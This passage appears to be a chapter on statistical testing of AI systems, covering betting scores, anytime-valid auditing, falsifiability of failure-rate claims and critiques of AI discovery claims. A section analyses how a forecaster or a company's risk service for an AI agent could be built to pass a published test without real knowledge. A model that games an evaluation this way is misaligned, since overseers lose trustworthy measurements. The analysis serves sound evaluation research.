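Sceptic bets imaginary money, and her capital measures how far the outcomes have discredited the forecasts. Statisticians call this capital a betting score or e-value. Vovk suggests reading it on Jeffreys's scale for comparing hypotheses, where a value below 1 is no evidence against Forecaster and a value above 10 is strong evidence. In a 2026 article, Shafer adds that how far the forecasts are discredited also depends on the players' reputations. He also notes that Sceptic must bet before she sees the outcome.

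In the running example, Forecaster gives each run a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. Suppose Sceptic suspects that the true rate is 3 in 1,000. She multiplies her capital by 0.003 ÷ 0.001 = 3 after each failure and by 0.997 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.998, after each run without one. The average of these multipliers, weighted by Forecaster's probabilities, is 0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998 = 1, as the rules require. If the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, her bets lose money on average, so large capital is evidence against every rate the claim allows.

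| Failures in 3,000 runs | Sceptic's final capital | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 57.7% |
| 7 | 5.4 | 3.3% |
| 8 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 49 | 0.4% |

Sceptic's capital equals the likelihood ratio that Neyman and Pearson used to choose their rejection region. Betting and Bayesian testing differ when the claim covers many rates, because a Bayesian averages the likelihood over those rates, while Sceptic needs a bet that is not favourable to her under any of them.

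Her result depends on how well she bets. If she had bet on a rate of 10 in 1,000, 8 failures would have left her with less than 0.0002, because every run without a failure would have cost her almost 1% of her capital. The best single rate to bet on was 8 in 3,000, which would have left her with 17, but she could know that rate only afterwards. If she is unsure, she can split her capital equally between two strategies and end with at least half of what the better one alone would have left her with.

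She can also check before the test whether the bet is worth making. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) points out that every bet implies a target, the score the bettor can hope for if her suspicion is right. If the rate really is 3 in 1,000, she can expect 9 failures in 3,000 runs, which would bring her capital to 49. With only 300 runs, the target would be about 1.5, so even a good result would prove little.

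### Ville's inequality

Ville proved that if the forecasts are correct, then for any c of at least 1,

P(Sceptic's capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1 ÷ c.

To see why, suppose Sceptic stops betting as soon as her capital reaches c. Since each bet is fair, her average capital over many repetitions of the game cannot exceed the 1 she started with. If she reached c in more than 1/c of the repetitions, those repetitions alone would push the average above 1.

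A tester who rejects the claim when her capital reaches 20 therefore has a false rejection rate of at most 5%, no matter how long she continues or why she stops. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues call methods with this property "anytime-valid" in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022). The inequality makes large gains against correct forecasts improbable, so Vovk regards the interpretation of probability behind his protocol as a betting version of Cournot's principle.

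Fisher's p-value does not have this property. Suppose the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and a tester recalculates the p-value after every run and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. She rejects the true claim within 3,000 runs in about 16% of tests, and she is certain to reject it eventually if she keeps testing. A tester who bets on 3 in 1,000 and stops when her capital reaches 20 rejects it within 3,000 runs in about 2.4% of tests.

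Betting also resolves the dispute between Bayesians and classical statisticians over whether a developer's stopping plan should matter. In the earlier example, a developer tested the hypothesis that her system fails at least 1 time in 1,000, and the first failure came on run 3,800. The verdict depended on when she had planned to stop. Suppose she had instead tested the hypothesis by betting on a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. Her capital would have passed 20 at run 3,743 and dropped to about 4 after the failure. She could have rejected the hypothesis at run 3,743 under either plan, with a false rejection rate of at most 5%. She can ignore her stopping plan, as a Bayesian would, and still have the error guarantee that classical statisticians want.

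### The price of stopping at will

After 8 failures in 3,000 runs, Sceptic's capital is about 16, short of the 20 she needs to reject the claim at the 5% level. Fisher's test does reject it, with a p-value of 1.2%. That p-value assumes that the tester looks only once, after exactly 3,000 runs, while the threshold of 20 is valid whenever she stops. If the true rate is 3 in 1,000, Fisher's test rejects the claim 79% of the time, and a bettor who checks her capital after every run reaches 20 within 3,000 runs about 70% of the time.

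The final capital can also understate the evidence. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) emphasises that Ville's inequality applies to the highest capital Sceptic reaches, not just the last. If the eighth failure came by run 2,898, her capital reached 20 then, and later runs without failures do not undo the rejection. When 8 failures fall at random among 3,000 runs, the last one comes that early about 76% of the time. If it came later, Sceptic has not reached 20, but she can keep testing, and a ninth failure by run 3,447 would take her past it. A tester who used Fisher's method and saw 6 failures, with a p-value of 8.4%, could not simply add more runs and recalculate.

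According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a tester who commits to a maximum number of runs can use a lower threshold than one who sets no limit, and may still stop earlier. For this bet and a maximum of 3,000 runs, a threshold of 11 keeps the false rejection rate just below 5%, so 8 failures are enough to reject the claim. In exchange, she cannot continue betting after run 3,000.

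*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) describes another way to reject a claim with less capital. If the tester stops before her capital reaches 20, she draws a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 20, and rejects the claim if her capital is at least that large. With a capital of 16, she has an 80% chance of rejecting. The false rejection rate is still at most 5%, but two testers with identical results can reach opposite verdicts, which would be hard to defend to a developer whose product failed because of the random draw.

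A score of 16 is also fairly strong evidence against the claim. In *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (2020), Vovk uses Jeffreys's rule of thumb to equate a p-value of 5% roughly with a betting score of 3.2 and a p-value of 1% with a score of 10. By that standard, 8 failures count at least as heavily against the claim in the betting test as in Fisher's. The result falls short only because the betting test requires a score of 20 to guarantee the error rate under all possible stopping rules.

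### Auditors who choose cases as they go

The freedom to adapt is most useful when each result takes a lot of work to get. If a doctor has to check every answer, an auditor may be able to test only 10 to 50 cases, and she will want to look where she has already found mistakes. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, explain why classical tests are not valid for such audits. Those tests assume that the tester fixed the sampling plan and the number of cases in advance, and many also rely on approximations that need large samples. It is also unclear what the results measure. If an auditor picks cases because she expects them to fail, their failure rate is a poor guide to the system's average performance.

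Zhou and colleagues therefore ask about groups of inputs instead of the average. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a certain share of all inputs, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a chosen threshold. They then set up two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null is that the system has no failure mode.
- The auditor's null is that her strategy will find one: from some point within a budget of m cases, every group she selects is a failure mode.

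An auditor who rejects the model's null has detected a failure mode. If she rejects her own null, the system has passed this particular audit.

The two hypotheses cannot both be true, but they are both false when the system has a failure mode and the auditor looks in the wrong places. As her budget grows without limit, they become complements, so that exactly one is true, if her strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the average score of the groups she selects eventually settles below the threshold. She can meet this condition by sampling at random and fitting a statistical model that, with enough data, learns how well the system does on each kind of input. Passing an audit by a strong auditor with a large budget then means that the system has no failure mode.

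To test the null hypothesis that the system meets an accuracy threshold on every sufficiently large group, the auditor picks one of these groups in each round, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will get it wrong. Suppose the threshold is 85% and she bets that accuracy is 65%. A mistake multiplies her capital by 0.35 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.3, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.65 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.76. If the null is true, none of the groups gives her a favourable bet, so Ville's inequality holds however she chooses them, even if she bases each choice on earlier results.

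Zhou and colleagues improve this simple bet by letting the auditor update the accuracy she bets on as results come in. They also let her divide her capital among bets that start at different times, so that early losses, while she is still learning where the failures are, don't use up the capital for later bets.

The auditor tests her null with a second capital, which she bets on correct answers. She starts these bets only at case m, and Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier would be useless. Before then she could still find a failure mode within her budget, so even when her null is false, no valid test can reject it at a rate above the permitted false rejection rate. She stops when either capital passes 20. Because at most one of the nulls is true, she needs no Bonferroni correction, and her chance of any false rejection is at most 5%.

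In their first experiment, they used 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark but simulated whether each answer was correct. The required accuracy was 85%, and the simulated system met it in biology and physics. In chemistry, the system had either one of three weaknesses, with accuracy ranges of 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% across question levels, or no weakness (92–96%). They ran 100 simulated audits of up to 250 answers for each setting. The adaptive auditor was a set of neural networks that predicted from a question's text whether the answer would be wrong and were retrained after every result.

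With both improvements to the bet, this auditor detected the weaknesses more often than with the simpler bets. An auditor that knew from the start where the failures were could finish in 15–25 answers. Two auditors with fixed plans did much worse and often passed flawed systems. One sampled evenly from known groups, and the other used a model trained beforehand on 30 answers. When there was no weakness, no method reported one, although the adaptive auditors needed many more answers to pass the system. Zhou and colleagues consider the longer test desirable, because a better auditor keeps finding harder cases.

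The second experiment used a real language-model pipeline that extracts information such as housing problems and substance use from patients' records. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and was below the 83% threshold in 11 of them. In 40 repetitions with up to 400 comparisons each, the same combination of improvements again had the highest power and needed the fewest comparisons of any method except an auditor that knew in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor did not know the categories, but it learned to sample the inaccurate ones more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). Results were similar in a third experiment on bird photographs, and in the first experiment when the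 budget m was 10 or 70 instead of 40.

The passes given to flawed systems are the most worrying result. The weak auditors would not have found the failure mode, so these passes are not statistical errors, but a customer who hears that a system "passed an audit with a 5% error rate" will probably think the system is sound. Rejecting the auditor's null shows only that she selected at least one group at or after case m that met the threshold.

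The guarantee for the model's null also requires the auditor to draw cases at random from a large enough group. A red-teamer who writes the most damaging prompt she can think of is not sampling at random, and the failures she provokes may come from a tiny share of real inputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem for auditors who generate their own test cases, and advise them to describe the result as a finding about the cases their method generates.

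### Betting that a system is good enough

Sceptic can also start by presuming that a system is not good enough. If the null hypothesis is a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000, she can bet all her capital on each run succeeding. Each success multiplies her capital by 1 ÷ 0.999, and the first failure reduces it to zero. After 3,000 runs without a failure, she has 20.1 times her starting capital, just enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

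*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) uses bets in this direction to certify that a model's average loss is below a target. The method combines a few human judgements with many cheap ones from another language model, the judge. The tester measures how far the judge's scores differ from human scores on the cases that humans have scored, and uses the difference to correct the judge's average on the other cases. The method also adjusts the weight given to the judge. In a simulation, the weight settled around 0.9 when the judge agreed with humans 99% of the time, around 0.5 at 90% agreement, and at 0 at 70% agreement.

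They applied the method to compressed versions of the model Llama 3.1 8B to find the smallest one that loses at most 10% of its performance on a set of trivia questions. Selecting by plain averages of either human or automated scores sometimes produced a model that lost more than 10%. Models selected by the betting methods stayed within the limit with the intended reliability of 90%.

A tester who wants to estimate a rate can bet against every possible value at once and keep the values against which her capital has stayed below 20 times its starting amount. With a probability of at least 95%, the true rate always stays in this set, so she can stop whenever the set is narrow enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tried to narrow the set faster in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* by using earlier models' results to pick the most informative benchmark questions, but picking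 questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better. Poor predictions slow the betting down, and if some questions are very unlikely to be selected, the tester has to make smaller bets to avoid going into debt.

### Forecasts of single events

In Vovk's protocol, Forecaster can use new information to announce a different probability in each round, and he does not need a theory of the whole series. The protocol therefore applies to risk estimates for one-off events, such as the release of a particular model, which have no long run of identical trials. Shafer notes that the forecaster may be a theory, a person or an AI.

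Suppose a developer estimates the risk of a serious incident for each of ten releases at 2%, 5%, 10%, 1%, 4%, 8%, 3%, 5%, 2% and 10%. A sceptic thinks the true risks are three times as high. For a release with estimated risk p, the sceptic's bet multiplies her capital by 3 if there is an incident and by (1 − 3p) ÷ (1 − p) if there is none. If the third, sixth and eighth releases lead to incidents, she ends with about 14.6 times her starting capital. On Jeffreys's scale, this is strong evidence against the developer's estimates, even if the releases have nothing in common except the developer who assessed them.

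A single forecast can also be discredited, but if the stated risk is small, it can only be shown to be too low. If the developer says 1% and the sceptic stakes all her money on an incident, she ends with 100 times her stake if one happens. If she stakes it all on no incident, she ends with at most 1.01 times her stake. One uneventful release therefore gives almost no evidence about whether 1% was too high, and checking that takes a long series of forecasts.

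Some risk estimates concern events decades away. Vovk shows that a sceptic can test these without waiting for the event, by treating the forecast as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event occurs. If a forecaster puts the probability of a disaster by 2050 at 10% this year and 20% next year, a sceptic who spent all her capital on the contract at the first price has doubled her money. One such revision is only weak evidence against the forecaster, because forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. But if a sceptic can repeatedly predict which way the forecasts will move, and multiplies her capital many times by betting on it, she has discredited the forecasts before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen.

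How much a forecaster's past success justifies trusting its next forecast is a separate question. Shafer's version of Cournot's principle allows a tester to predict that a forecaster who has consistently withstood a betting strategy will withstand a similar one in future. Vovk is more willing to trust a published forecasting method than a person, since a person's forecasts can suddenly get worse for many reasons. The same caution seems right for an AI forecaster whose developer keeps updating it.

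### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster who knows how he will be tested may be able to pass without knowing anything about the events. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example in which a tester checks whether the average forecast is close to the share of events that occur. The forecaster starts with 50%. From then on he forecasts 0% whenever his forecasts so far add up to more than the number of events that have occurred, and 100% whenever they add up to less. The two totals always differ by one half, so after 1,000 rounds his average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the share of events that occurred, whatever happened.

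A bettor would expose this forecaster as soon as something happened that he had given a probability of 0. But an ignorant forecaster can pass more demanding tests too. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that for any test that does not reject correct forecasts, someone can produce forecasts that it will not reject on any sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to series with no fixed end. They consider tests that rarely reject the true probabilities, whatever they are, and that use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. If such a test has a false rejection rate of 5%, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, whatever the outcomes. Shmaya proved a similar result in 2008 for practically every test of this kind that uses an infinite record.

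The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which nature chooses the outcomes, he could announce them and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, under suitable conditions, a player who can do this well against any strategy he knows in advance also has a single randomised strategy that does almost as well against all of them. The forecaster therefore draws his forecasts at random from a distribution that he can calculate from the test alone.

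*Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) shows that a forecaster can prevent a sceptic from growing rich if she must reveal, before each forecast, how she would bet at every probability he might announce. If she would bet on the event at every probability, he announces 100%, and if she would always bet against it, he announces 0%. In either case her bet cannot make a profit. If she would bet on the event at low probabilities and against it at high ones, he announces the probability at which she switches, where she bets nothing. If her bets jump abruptly at that point, he picks at random between a probability just below it and one just above. The result assumes that the outcomes do not depend on his random choices.

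Vovk and Shafer suggest that such forecasts may be better described as "descriptions of the past" than as predictions, because they succeed whatever happens. Suppose a company runs a service that updates its estimate of an agent's risk after every incident, and a regulator publishes the exact test the service must pass. The company could design the service to pass without learning anything about what makes the agent dangerous. The test would still have the correct false rejection rate, but it would have almost no power against this company.

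These results depend on assumptions that a tester can sometimes avoid:

- **The forecaster knows the test.** Choosing a test at random does not help if he knows the odds of each choice, but Olszewski and Sandroni show that no randomised strategy passes all such tests at once. In Vovk's ordinary protocol, Sceptic sees the forecast before she bets, and she need not tell anyone how she would have responded to a different one.
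- **Any theory might be true.** If the tester rules out some theories beforehand, the proof can fail. It fails, for example, if forecasts between 40% and 60% are forbidden, but not if all forecasts must lie between 0% and 1%, which is the more likely restriction for rare failures. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing when the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability, as in independent runs at a constant failure rate.
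- **The forecaster has unlimited computing power.** Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only with a very demanding computation.
- **The forecaster reveals only one forecast at a time.** A tester can instead ask for his whole theory at the start, including what he would forecast after every possible series of outcomes.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, use the last of these escapes. Their test passes the true theory with probability one, and for every randomised strategy an ignorant forecaster might use, there are sequences of outcomes on which the forecaster is certain to fail. The tester has to judge the theory partly by its forecasts for situations that have not arisen. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, and they do not confidently recommend the test. For any finite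 list of theories that a tester considers plausible, an ignorant forecaster can choose a strategy that passes with high probability if one of them is true. The test mainly deters forecasters who fear the worst case.

A developer who commits to "at most 1 in 1,000" before the test cannot adjust the number as failures come in. Vovk and Shafer point out that outcomes can refute a probability distribution specified fully in advance, but that claiming events follow some completely unknown distribution says very little. A developer who promises only that each run has some probability of failure, and who knows the test and states that probability run by run, has therefore promised almost nothing.

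## Which claims can be falsified or verified at all

People have to choose a threshold to decide whether 8 failures in 3,000 runs falsify the claim that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. For the claim to be falsifiable, there has to be an acceptable method of testing that would eventually expose it if it were false. In *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, Genin argues that people can determine whether a claim is falsifiable without agreeing on which results falsify it.

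### Exposing a false claim eventually

Genin starts from claims that need no statistics, such as "this program will never halt". Someone who watches the program and withholds judgement until it halts will never draw a false conclusion. If the claim is false, she will eventually find out, though nobody can say how long it will take.

A statistical tester has to accept some risk of error. Genin therefore calls a hypothesis statistically falsifiable if, for every error rate the tester might tolerate, however small, there is a method that

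- rejects the hypothesis with at most that probability if it is true, at every sample size, and
- rejects it with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows if it is false.

When the method doesn't reject the hypothesis, it yields no conclusion. Genin adds that even the person watching the program runs a small risk of error, because radiation sometimes flips bits in a computer's memory. Engineers can make these flips as rare as they like but cannot rule them out.

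He gives an explicit method for claims of the form "the failure rate is at most b". After n runs, the tester rejects the claim if the share of failures is at least b + tₙ, where

tₙ = √( ln(π²n² ÷ 6α) ÷ 2n )

and α is the error rate she tolerates. If the claim is true, the probability of exceeding this margin after n runs is at most 6α ÷ (π²n²). These probabilities add up to α over all n, so she has at most a probability of α of ever rejecting a true claim. The margin shrinks towards zero, so she will eventually reject the claim if the true rate is above b.

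The method is far too cautious for practical use. With α = 5%, it needs about 175 failures in 3,000 runs to reject "at most 1 in 1,000", while Fisher's test needs 7. If a system fails 3 times in 1,000, the method needs more than 4 million runs to reject the claim. It still proves that the claim is falsifiable, because the definition doesn't limit how long a refutation can take. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects to similar accounts of falsifiability because they lack such a limit, and proposes a stricter notion that includes one.

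Genin worries about replication because a method can meet his definition even though collecting more data sometimes makes it worse. In his example, a new migraine drug is better than the old one, and researchers have more than a 50% chance of detecting this in a pilot study of 100 patients but only a 40% chance in a replication with 150. Standard tests of failure counts have the same defect. Suppose a tester uses a 5% threshold to test the claim that a system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs, and the true rate is 3 in 1,000. With 3,200 runs, she rejects the claim at 7 or more failures, and her power is 84%. With 3,300 runs, a system failing at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 7 or more failures over 5% of the time, so she needs 8 to reject the claim, and her power falls to 77%.

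His stronger definition therefore requires that, as the sample grows, the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis never falls by more than the tolerated error rate, and the probability of rejecting a true one shrinks steadily towards zero. He would have liked to forbid any fall in the first probability, but he proves that this is usually impossible if the second must shrink to zero. Genin's theorem shows that exactly the same hypotheses are falsifiable under the stronger definition as under the weaker one. In the proof, the tester ignores extra data until she reaches a sample size at which they help. In the example, she could judge 3,300 runs by the first 3,200 alone.

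### The number line of failure rates

In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) showed that, under weak assumptions, the falsifiable claims are exactly the closed ones. A claim about a failure rate picks out a set of rates between 0 and 1, and the claim is closed if this set contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. "At most 1 in 1,000" is closed because it includes 0.001, whereas "below 1 in 1,000" is not, because it includes rates arbitrarily close to 0.001 but not 0.001 itself. The theorem also covers claims about whole probability distributions, with a suitable definition of closeness.

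The claim that a rate is "below 1 in 1,000" isn't falsifiable. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, which makes the claim false. A method that falsifies the claim must, with enough runs, reject it at least 90% of the time. But for any fixed number of runs, a system with a very slightly lower rate produces each possible result with almost the same probability as this one. The method would therefore reject the claim almost as often for that system, although the claim is true of it.

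Genin and Kelly call a hypothesis verifiable if its negation is falsifiable. A tester can then limit the chance of accepting the hypothesis when it is false. If it is true, the tester is more and more likely to accept it as the sample grows. This is much weaker than conclusive proof. "Below 1 in 1,000" is verifiable in this sense because its negation, "at least 1 in 1,000", is closed.

The table shows how both definitions apply to claims about AI systems, assuming that the system does not change during the test and that the scoring has no errors.

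| Claim | Verdict | Reason | Sampling assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never does X | Falsifiable | One failure refutes it, but a tiny failure rate could always remain undetected | Independent runs on prompts drawn from the sampling frame |
| It sometimes does X | Verifiable | One failure proves it | Same |
| It does X at most 1 time in 1,000 | Falsifiable | The claim includes its limit | Same |
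| It does X less than 1 time in 1,000 | Verifiable | The claim excludes its limit | Same |
| It does X exactly 1 time in 1,000 | Falsifiable | A large enough sample exposes any other rate, but rates arbitrarily close to 1 in 1,000 always remain possible | Same |
| Two versions behave identically | Falsifiable | A large enough sample exposes any difference, but a smaller one could always remain | Independent runs of both versions on prompts from the same frame |
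| Some prompt brings X out | Verifiable | One success proves it, but failed attempts leave other prompts and rare responses | Testers eventually try every prompt, as often as necessary |
| No method of elicitation would bring X out | Falsifiable | One success refutes it | Testers can list all the methods and eventually try each one, as often as necessary |
| It will not do X in the next 3,000 runs | Both | The 3,000 runs settle it | Testers observe every run |
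| Exactly 3 of these 100 prompts can bring X out | Neither | See below | Independent runs of every prompt, as many as necessary |

The last claim is meaningful. If two of the prompts have produced X so far, the tester cannot reject the claim with a limited error rate, because a third might produce X very rarely, however long the test has lasted. If three have produced X, she cannot accept the claim either, because a fourth might do so later. In the experiment with Gemma 3n, longer testing turned up many new failing prompts. The tester can always give the number of prompts that have produced X so far as her answer. At some point that answer will become correct and stay correct, but she won't know when it has. Genin thinks that many important scientific hypotheses, especially causal ones, are similar, and that it would be wrong to call them unscientific.

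### How the sampling changes the verdict

If two descriptions of a system match on the probability of every possible test result, no amount of test data can distinguish them. For example, a tester who runs each prompt only once can't test the claim "every prompt has the same failure rate", but repeating the prompts makes the claim falsifiable.

Scoring errors cause the same problem. If an automated judge flags 1 response in 1,000, the system might fail at that rate, or it might never fail and the flags might all be false alarms. A tester who doesn't know the judge's false alarm rate can't falsify even the claim "the system never does X" from the judge's verdicts alone, and has to check the flagged responses some other way.

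The sampling assumption matters most for the claim that "no method of elicitation would bring X out". Genin considers a similar worry about ravens: even if one raven isn't black, nothing guarantees that anyone will ever see it. One could restate the claim as "all ravens that anyone will ever observe are black". Similarly, one could claim that no method anyone ever tries will bring X out, which a single success would also refute. But restating the claim does not enable a safety team to find the successful method before an attacker does. The team could in principle list all prompts up to a certain length, but it can't list techniques that nobody has invented yet.

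*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* illustrates how much testing a hypothesis depends on who chooses the observations. A physicist testing a hypothesis about collisions between bosons may wait indefinitely for a relevant collision if she has to take whatever occurs, but she can produce one directly if she controls the experiment. Similarly, a tester who samples ordinary conversations may never see an attack that a red team would try early.

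A small change of wording can also change whether "some prompt brings X out" can be verified or falsified. With infinitely many possible prompts, the claim that some prompt brings X out at least half the time is neither falsifiable nor verifiable. It isn't falsifiable because, however many prompts the tester has ruled out, the next one might work. It isn't verifiable because the only prompt that works might do so exactly half the time, and no test can distinguish that from slightly less than half. Changing "at least half" to "more than half" would make the claim verifiable, and the original wording would be falsifiable if the list of prompts were finite.

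### Can a test confirm "exactly 1 in 1,000"?

The table gives "at most 1 in 1,000" and "below 1 in 1,000" opposite verdicts, although the two claims differ only when the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. In practice, a developer who wants to establish "at most" can try to verify "below", which implies it. If "at most" is true, this is impossible only at that exact rate.

Dale (2024), in *Confirming the Null*, asks the more practical question of whether any result could confirm a claim, even if some true claims of that kind would never get such a result. His method uses a confidence interval, a range of rates computed to contain the true rate in at least a stated share of tests. The result confirms the claim if the whole interval lies within the range the claim allows, and rejects it if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive. For the running example,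 a 90% interval limits the chance of error on each side to 5%.

| Failures in 3,000 runs | 90% interval, failures per 1,000 runs | "At most 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.998 | Confirmed |
| 3 | 0.27 to 2.58 | Inconclusive |
| 8 | 1.33 to 4.81 | Rejected |

Dale proves that a test can confirm a claim about a rate only if the claim covers a continuous range of rates. No result can confirm "exactly 1 in 1,000" or "never", because the interval calculated from any result always contains other rates. A tester can confirm "between 0.5 and 2 in 1,000". For example, 10 failures in 10,000 runs give an interval from 0.54 to 1.70 in 1,000, which lies within that range. Dale concludes that scientists put too much emphasis on hypotheses that specify an exact value.

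Genin and Mayo appear to disagree about hypotheses such as "the coin is precisely fair". Genin treats this as a model example of a falsifiable hypothesis. But he points out that it can't pass a severe test in Mayo and Spanos's sense, because a very slightly biased coin could have produced any sequence that seems to support it. He therefore distinguishes falsifiability from severe testability.

For the claim "exactly 1 in 1,000", severity is the probability that a system with some other rate would have produced a count further from the expected number than the observed count was. For rates very close to 1 in 1,000, that probability is practically the same as the two-sided p-value. If the claim is true, the p-value in a large test is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the severity exceeds 0.95 in only about 5% of tests. This happens when the count lands almost exactly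 on the expected number, and more runs don't make it more likely.

Glymour's *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* proves a similar result for claims that an average exceeds some value. If that value is the true average, the severity of the claim is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 at every sample size, whereas the power of an ordinary test against a fixed alternative approaches 1 as the sample grows. Glymour concludes that a tester must require ever higher severity as her samples grow if she wants her errors to disappear.

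This is a problem only at the boundary. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the severity of "below 1 in 1,000" does not converge as the sample grows, but the severity of "below 1.1 in 1,000" approaches 1. Mayo advises drawing conclusions of the second kind. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, accept agreement with a null hypothesis only as evidence that a particular discrepancy is absent, and only if the test would probably have revealed it.

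Genin and Mayo can agree about the tests themselves. Both let a tester reject the claim that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and neither lets her conclude that the claim is true because a test didn't reject it. They disagree about whether to call a claim "testable" only if passing a test can support it. Genin's usage seems better, because it would be odd to call a claim untestable when 30 failures in 3,000 runs would persuade nearly everyone to give it up.

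Dale tries to reconcile the two views by replacing the exact claim with one that has a margin of error. A theory passes a severe test if the confidence interval for its error lies entirely within a margin the tester considers acceptable. He argues that severe testing needs a change like this because, for any theory, one can construct a rival that makes the same predictions about the experiment. Someone then has to choose the margin. A margin of 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 may be reasonable for a spam filter but too wide for a system that controls a reactor.

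### Claims that rule out too little

Unlike the claims in the table, "The model rarely reveals personal data in normal use" doesn't clearly specify what would make it true. After 8 failures in 3,000 runs, the developer can reply that this is rare, that a work address is not personal data, or that the prompts were not normal. No theorem about closed sets applies, because the claim doesn't specify a set of failure rates.

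Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, proposes measuring how much a theory rules out by, roughly, the share of possible patterns of results that it cannot explain. If a model can pass or fail each of ten prompts, there are 1,024 possible patterns. "It passes all ten" rules out 1,023 of them, "it fails at most one" rules out 1,013, and "it passes at least one" rules out only one. "It may sometimes make mistakes" rules out none, so no result can falsify it. Balduzzi proves that the more a theory rules out, the closer someone using it can come to predicting new cases as well as it explains past ones.

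Even the claim that a model fails in "at most 1 in 1,000" runs rules out no test result until testers agree on a rule for rejecting it. If they agree to reject it at 8 or more failures in 3,000 runs, it rules out almost all possible records. A developer who says a model "rarely" reveals personal data could make that claim testable too by stating an upper limit on the rate, a scoring rule and a sampling frame before the test.

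### Are claims of new reasoning refutable?

Some of the most prominent claims about AI are that language models can make scientific discoveries or reason as people do. In *The Refutability Gap* (January 2026), Mossel argues that such claims are not properly scientific because the published reports don't allow anyone to refute them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an OpenAI model solved a famous open mathematical problem "in one shot" that May. Later in the year, models solved other open problems with proofs that a computer can check step by step.

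The claim that a model can prove new theorems has the form "it sometimes does X". One success verifies such a claim, but no number of failures can refute it, so Popper's demand for refutability fits it poorly. The question is whether the success was genuine, and Mossel's four reasons are more convincing as doubts about that.

Mossel asks how anyone can know that a result is new. Developers keep their training data private, and a model might have found the result there, worded differently or in another language. But "nobody had proved this before" is falsifiable, because one earlier proof would refute it, and anyone who knows of such a proof can produce it without seeing the training data. If a famous problem had already been solved, many experts would have recognised the solution and had every reason to publish it. A forgotten or private proof is still possible, so novelty is never certain,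 but that is also true of human discoveries. His doubt is stronger for a minor lemma that few people have looked for.

He also objects that developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. A computer can still check whether a proof is correct without access to the model that found it. But to test a claim about how often a model succeeds, such as "this model solves at least 1 in 10 problems of this kind", other researchers need access to the same version.

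Mossel's third complaint is that reports usually leave out the conversations between the researchers and the model, so readers can't tell who had the important ideas. Computer-checked proofs don't show this, because the checker only confirms that each step follows. A solution "in one shot" leaves less room for human help than a long exchange, but readers need the full prompt to confirm that it contained no decisive hint. Mossel adds that one transcript may not be enough, because many models carry over summaries from earlier chats.

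Finally, he points out that researchers seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved without AI. Unreported failures can make a statistical result worthless, but they don't invalidate a checked proof, because repeated attempts can't make a false theorem provable. They do hide the success rate and the cost. If a company tries 500 open problems and announces only the 5 it solved, the proofs are sound, but readers can't tell that the model's success rate is 1%. Decades of failed attempts on a famous problem show that it was hard for people, but they don't show what a well-funded team would have achieved in the same months without AI.

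Mossel wants developers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model and the full transcript. This is more than necessary for a proof that a computer has checked. The transcript and a count of the attempts would answer most of the remaining questions, and companies could release both without releasing the model. His criticism is strongest against the claims that models have human-level general intelligence or reason in a human way. Checking a proof by computer doesn't show how the model found it, and further proofs can't settle whether a model has "human-like reasoning" until someone specifies which observations would count as evidence against it.

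## What a test with no failures shows

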